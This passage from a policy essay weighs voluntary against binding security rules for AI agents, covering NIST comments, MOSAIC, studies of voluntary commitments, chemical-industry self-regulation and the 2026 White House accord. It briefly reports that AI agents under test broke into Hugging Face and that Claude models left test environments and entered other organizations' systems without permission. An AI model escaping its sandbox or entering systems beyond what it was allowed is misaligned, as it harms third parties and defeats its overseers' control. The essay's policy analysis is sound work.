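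That is a strong argument for letting industry experts help write the rules, but a weaker one for making the rules voluntary, because the same experts can work on binding ones. Rob van der Veer founded the OWASP AI Exchange, another OWASP project, and also co-edits the security standard for the EU's AI Act, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). Governments also have some expertise. TechNet's example of a good open tool for testing agents was Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

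The most common request in the replies was for NIST to extend its existing guidance to agents without building a separate regime. Amazon, Microsoft and CSET all asked for this. BSA (2026) similarly stressed modernizing traditional cybersecurity defenses without replacing them. These requests are very weak evidence of what the filers think Congress should do, because NIST had asked about guidance and can issue nothing stronger. Even a company that wanted a binding law had little reason to ask NIST for one. TechNet did warn against mandates, so its letter is good evidence of its own view of them.

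### Conflicting rules and conflicting guidance

If many states wrote their own security rules for agents, a developer might have to satisfy all of them, even where they conflict. TechNet asks for "harmonized, standards-based approaches" to avoid this. The banking groups want NIST to bring interested parties together to agree on a short set of voluntary documents.

Voluntary guidance has become fragmented too. On April 21, 2026, representatives of OWASP, NIST, CoSAI and four other organizations formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) to reconcile their guidance. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization that co-hosted the meeting, said defenders had complained for two years that "conflicting guidance is slowing them down". His students get different answers from respected sources when they ask which framework to follow. At MOSAIC's public launch in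 May, the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) described frameworks and recommendations that "often conflict". One of the group's first tasks was to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean. The number of frameworks is also evident in OWASP's 2026 list, which now has a helpful appendix matching its ten risks to nine other frameworks.

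The members of MOSAIC had some reason to emphasize the problem, since they were announcing a solution to it. Conflicting guidance also does less harm than conflicting law, because a company can choose one framework and ignore the rest. MOSAIC is itself a voluntary effort, so the industry can fairly cite it if it succeeds. But the organizations published competing guidance for three years before they sat down together, and one national law would remove conflicts between state laws more directly. TechNet makes a similar point about privacy in the same letter, saying that a national law could reduce a patchwork of requirements.

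### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

The filers largely assume that companies will follow good guidance. The two banking groups predicted to NIST that the kind they wanted "would facilitate industry adoption", according to Cybersecurity Dive. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new LLM list in its first 48 hours and more than 30,000 LinkedIn members for its generative AI security project. Those figures show a lot of interest in a technical document, but they don't measure how many companies have followed it, which may involve months of work to redesign a product such as an email assistant.

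Some organizations may want to follow the guidance but be unable to. The SANS Institute reports that 60 percent of organizations in its 2026 workforce research said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats. A mandate would not supply those skills, although it might lead managers to pay for them.

There is better evidence about the eight voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each one. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters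 of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where Wang and colleagues looked for secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could reach the weights. They give the average score for this as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because Palantir has a zero in the text and a perfect score in the detailed results. With either figure, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

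A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found a company had broken its word. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and too much detail could help a thief. Some of them also did little model development. The study shows that outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies were protecting their weights, not that most of them were careless. That is a serious problem for a voluntary system, because companies don't risk their reputations by ignoring a standard if nobody can tell which ones comply.

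Some of the results are more favorable to the industry. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. Membership may encourage better behavior, or careful companies may be more likely to join. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

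The chemical industry has a longer record with shared standards. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 the American industry's trade association started a program of safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care. One company's accident could damage the reputation of every chemical maker, so all of them had reason to want higher standards. But each could also leave the expense to the others. Lenox (2004) discusses this problem, known as free riding, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

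In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used federal data on toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from belonging to a program without meeting its requirements.

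Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's defense that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced "a new mandatory security program with third-party verification". King later came to think that self-regulation can work under certain conditions. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programs draw on pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. If he is right, trade associations should be wary of winning the argument against mandates too completely, since voluntary standards may work partly because legislators might step in if they fail.

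Pollution is an imperfect comparison. A chemical leak mostly harms the neighbors, but poor security often harms the company itself first, so the company has more reason to prevent it. The comparison fits better when an AI company's mistake mostly hurts someone else, as when an assistant leaks a customer's files.

### Whether customers can enforce good practice

The industry responds to these studies by arguing that customers can enforce good practice without any new law. TechNet calls federal purchasing "a powerful lever" and wants agencies to consider a vendor's security record before they buy. It expects vendors to respond by building stronger security into the products they sell to everyone. The banking groups asked NIST to design something like a nutrition label for agents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). Each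 label would give buyers the same basic information, with more detail for riskier or more complex uses.

A large bank that refused to buy unlabeled agents could probably change a vendor's behavior faster than a regulator could. A label would also help fix the problem Wang and colleagues found, because it would give outsiders something to check. Wang and colleagues also found that every company publicized its models' capabilities, which suggests that vendors disclose what buyers ask about.

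But banks are unusual customers because they have security staff, large budgets and government examiners who inspect them. ABA Banking Journal reports that in November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance for its examiners on how banks use AI. A bank questions vendors about security partly because its own regulator may question the bank. A dental practice that buys the same email assistant has no bank examiner to answer to and probably nobody on staff who could interpret the label.

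Buyers also have little reason to pay for protecting people outside the transaction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI was still testing, so no buyer could have insisted on better security.

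## What companies gain, and where they disagree

The trade associations prefer voluntary guidance to binding rules, even though neither courts nor customers reliably make companies follow the guidance. They say rules written too early would slow a useful technology without making it much safer. In its reply to NIST, the Consumer Technology Association pointed to annual revenue of $450 billion to $650 billion by 2030, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

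Critics suspect that companies also favor voluntary guidance because it may cost them less, let them influence its content, give them a benchmark to cite in court, and prevent stricter laws. Companies rarely admit to such motives, so most of the evidence is circumstantial. Nor would these motives make their arguments wrong, since an association can save its members money by opposing a bad rule.

### Lower compliance costs

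Cost is the easiest motive to establish, because companies openly complain about premature and overlapping rules. Under voluntary guidance, a company can skip any measure it thinks isn't worth the money. A binding rule takes away that choice and adds paperwork, inspections and possible fines.

For the largest developers, though, the direct expense is probably small. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Companies of that size can afford to keep logs and list their agents' permissions. Delay would cost them much more. If a rule required developers to prove a model was secure before release, a rival outside the rule's reach might release one first.

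Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this kind of self-interest will prevail even among executives who worry about safety. His example is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in September for slower AI development but did not delay the company's public share sale. That is weak evidence, since a company can raise money without speeding up its research. OpenAI's Sam Altman did postpone a share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI kept seeking private funding.

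Compliance costs don't give every company a reason to oppose mandates. These costs burden small firms most, so a large firm may benefit from an expensive rule that hurts its rivals more. If cost were the main motive, one would expect some of the largest developers to accept mandates, and a few have.

### Influence over the content

In a letter to NIST, TechNet asked the agency to use CoSAI's principles and SAIF "as a basis for any guidance on agentic AI". Google, a TechNet member, wrote SAIF and helped found CoSAI, so TechNet was asking a government agency to build on a member's work. In the same letter, TechNet gave Agent2Agent, a protocol Google created, as an example of how agents could communicate safely.

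If NIST agreed to TechNet's request, Google would already be doing much of what the guidance recommended, and some of its competitors would have to adapt. The request is documented, but a commercial motive for it is an inference. TechNet openly described the documents as industry work and may simply have recommended what its members know and use. CoSAI's advice to limit an agent's access is also close to that of OWASP, which has no AI products to sell.

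The inference is stronger when a company recommends a design that matches its own product and reasonable alternatives exist, as is happening with agent identity. When an agent contacts a bank's website, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what it may do. Many of the replies to NIST proposed giving agents verifiable credentials, and Wallsten and Oh Lam found that several companies promoted their own approach as the foundation. Okta, which sells login services, wants NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming service based on domain names.

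Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington research group, worry that once NIST chooses one firm's design, every other firm would have to build to it and its owner would gain a lasting advantage. They doubt that keeping the standard voluntary would do much to prevent this, because they expect courts, government buyers and insurers to adopt it anyway. A startup with a different but equally secure way to identify agents would be free to ignore the standard, but it might then lose federal contracts, pay more for insurance and have a harder time defending itself in a negligence case.

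Wallsten and Oh Lam are less worried, for now, about regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own benefit. The replies came from model developers, cloud platforms, identity vendors and makers of monitoring tools, among others, and they think no single layer is concentrated enough for one firm to define the framework. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will dictate the result, but a weaker reason to doubt that large companies as a group will get what they want. Firms at different layers can disagree about identity and still all prefer light rules, and some, including Google and Microsoft, operate at several layers.

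ACT | The App Association, a trade group that represents small software developers, told NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of the biggest cloud companies. A four-person company can't staff a monitoring center around the clock the way a giant cloud provider can. Wallsten and Oh Lam say that no other group raised the effect on competition directly. TechNet came close when it warned that "pay to play" identification schemes could shut out startups and open-source projects, which suggests that TechNet isn't only looking after its largest members.

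### A benchmark to point to in court

A company accused of negligence can defend itself more easily if it can show that it followed recognized guidance. Some states have written this advantage into law. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense against certain data breach suits if their security programs follow a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives a similar defense to companies that follow NIST's guidance on AI risk.

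Elsewhere the protection is less certain. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios, but a federal appeals court still held the tug owners liable, because an industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company therefore can't count on winning a lawsuit just because it followed guidance its own industry wrote.

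There is little direct evidence that companies support voluntary frameworks because they want a benchmark to defend themselves against lawsuits, though the suits against OpenAI show that the legal risk is real. A binding performance-based rule could also supply a benchmark, and probably a clearer one. The wish for a benchmark therefore better explains why companies want standards than why they want those standards to be voluntary.

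### Heading off stricter law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains how self-regulation can prevent legislation. In their model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it does, both sides lobby and legislators set a rule. Companies can prevent the campaign, and so the law, by restraining themselves just enough that campaigning doesn't seem worth the effort.

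Suppose, for example, that a security law would be worth $12 million to the public and cost companies $10 million, and that a campaign costing the public $5 million would be sure to get it passed. The public would gain $7 million by campaigning. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth slightly more than $7 million to the public, the public is better off not campaigning. Companies are also better off than under the law, as long as the measures cost them less than $10 million.

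Now suppose the campaign would cost $11 million. The public would gain only $1 million from it, so companies could prevent the campaign with measures worth barely more than that to the public. If the campaign cost more than $12 million, companies wouldn't need to do anything. So the quality of self-regulation depends partly on how easily the public could get a law instead.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett concluded that when companies act voluntarily to head off regulation, both they and the public can gain under some conditions, because nobody has to pay for a political fight. They also found that American companies reduced toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members. They used membership to measure the threat of regulation, but it may also reflect local customers and employees who would have wanted cleaner factories anyway.

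In the fall of 2026, the threat of a federal AI law looked weak. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. If federal law had been the only threat, the model would predict modest voluntary measures. But companies also faced state laws, lawsuits and considerable public alarm.

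### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, both founders of CoSAI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) call the commitments the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The signed text quoted in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly the same document, because the date, signatories and contents match.

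It sets out four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
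4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The language about hacking clearly came from incidents involving AI companies. Mascellino notes that, besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

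Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies had a commercial reason to comply: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Asked who would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. Yet the FTC's ban on deceptive practices may be the accord's best chance of having legal force, because a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never arranges one might be deceiving its customers.

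Deadlines followed on December 3. Each company agreed that by December 31 it would form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

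These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary commitments, since outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor, but they would learn less about the quality of the audit. Stan found no date by which auditors must finish. Companies are also due to name auditors a month before their own standards are due, and the auditors will presumably audit against those standards. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law requires public companies to have an auditor, and a separate oversight board inspects the auditors.

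The accord is mixed evidence that companies are trying to prevent legislation. It let the administration respond to a series of alarming incidents without a new law. But the signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they would take the steps regardless. They risked little by accepting this, because Congress was deadlocked. If Congress codified the steps, the law would be based on principles that, according to Zuckerberg, the companies' own leaders had drafted.

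Among the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord "a start". But according to Basu, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated it as if the job were done.

### An industry regulator, or a cartel?

Some of the largest developers have considered going well beyond the guidance TechNet asked for. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies were developing the idea by September. They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers. An AI version with the same powers could issue binding rules.

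Some in the industry oppose the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere helped found CoSAI alongside all three companies, so it evidently doesn't object to shared standards in general. CoSAI's advice doesn't bind Cohere, but a testing body run by its largest competitors might be able to keep Cohere's models off the market.

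Gomez has an interest in saying this, but the legal worry behind the word is real. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and a safety motive doesn't excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Setting technical standards through an open process is usually lawful, but rivals that jointly decided when each could release a product would have a much weaker legal defense unless Congress had authorized it.

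Government backing creates a legal difficulty because the Constitution limits how much public power a private body can hold. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the federal securities regulator could review the decision. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) urges caution about copying FINRA for AI.

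Nvidia, which leads its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has objected to the alarm behind such proposals. The day before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and said they had no basis in science. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord beside Amodei, who had been urging the industry to slow down. Since both men signed it despite their disagreement, the accord was unlikely to require much.

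### Who supported California's law

Companies had already split over SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before it passed. It said it would prefer a federal standard but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. In August, OpenAI had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had made comparable commitments to the federal government or under European rules. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, opposed the bill. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

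In its main argument for SB 53, Anthropic described a problem similar to free-riding in the chemical industry. It said that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but competition could tempt them to cut back, and a law would hold everyone to the same minimum. Supporting the bill was also a relatively small burden for Anthropic, because it already did much of what the bill required and its rivals would have to keep doing it too. Its conduct is consistent with both sincere concern about safety and commercial interest, and it is impossible to tell from the public record how much each motivated it. The same is true of most companies that opposed the bill.

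### Reactions from outside the industry

In a letter dated September 16, 2026, less than two weeks before the White House meeting, civil society groups demanded binding standards, but the accord set voluntary ones. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, said that reducing the harm from AI would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race among developers. Responding to Amodei's comparison of Anthropic's outside monitors to bank examiners, Karpf wrote that banks listen to examiners because the government can impose serious penalties.

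In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also published by Cato, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but said that it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

Cato and the letter's signatories may be closer on security than on AI in general. Frazier would support new governance only for clear market failures and cases where legal uncertainty holds back important work. Economists count harm to people outside a transaction as a market failure, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. A narrow rule about containing models during testing could therefore meet Frazier's criteria, though he might still prefer to leave the matter to the courts.
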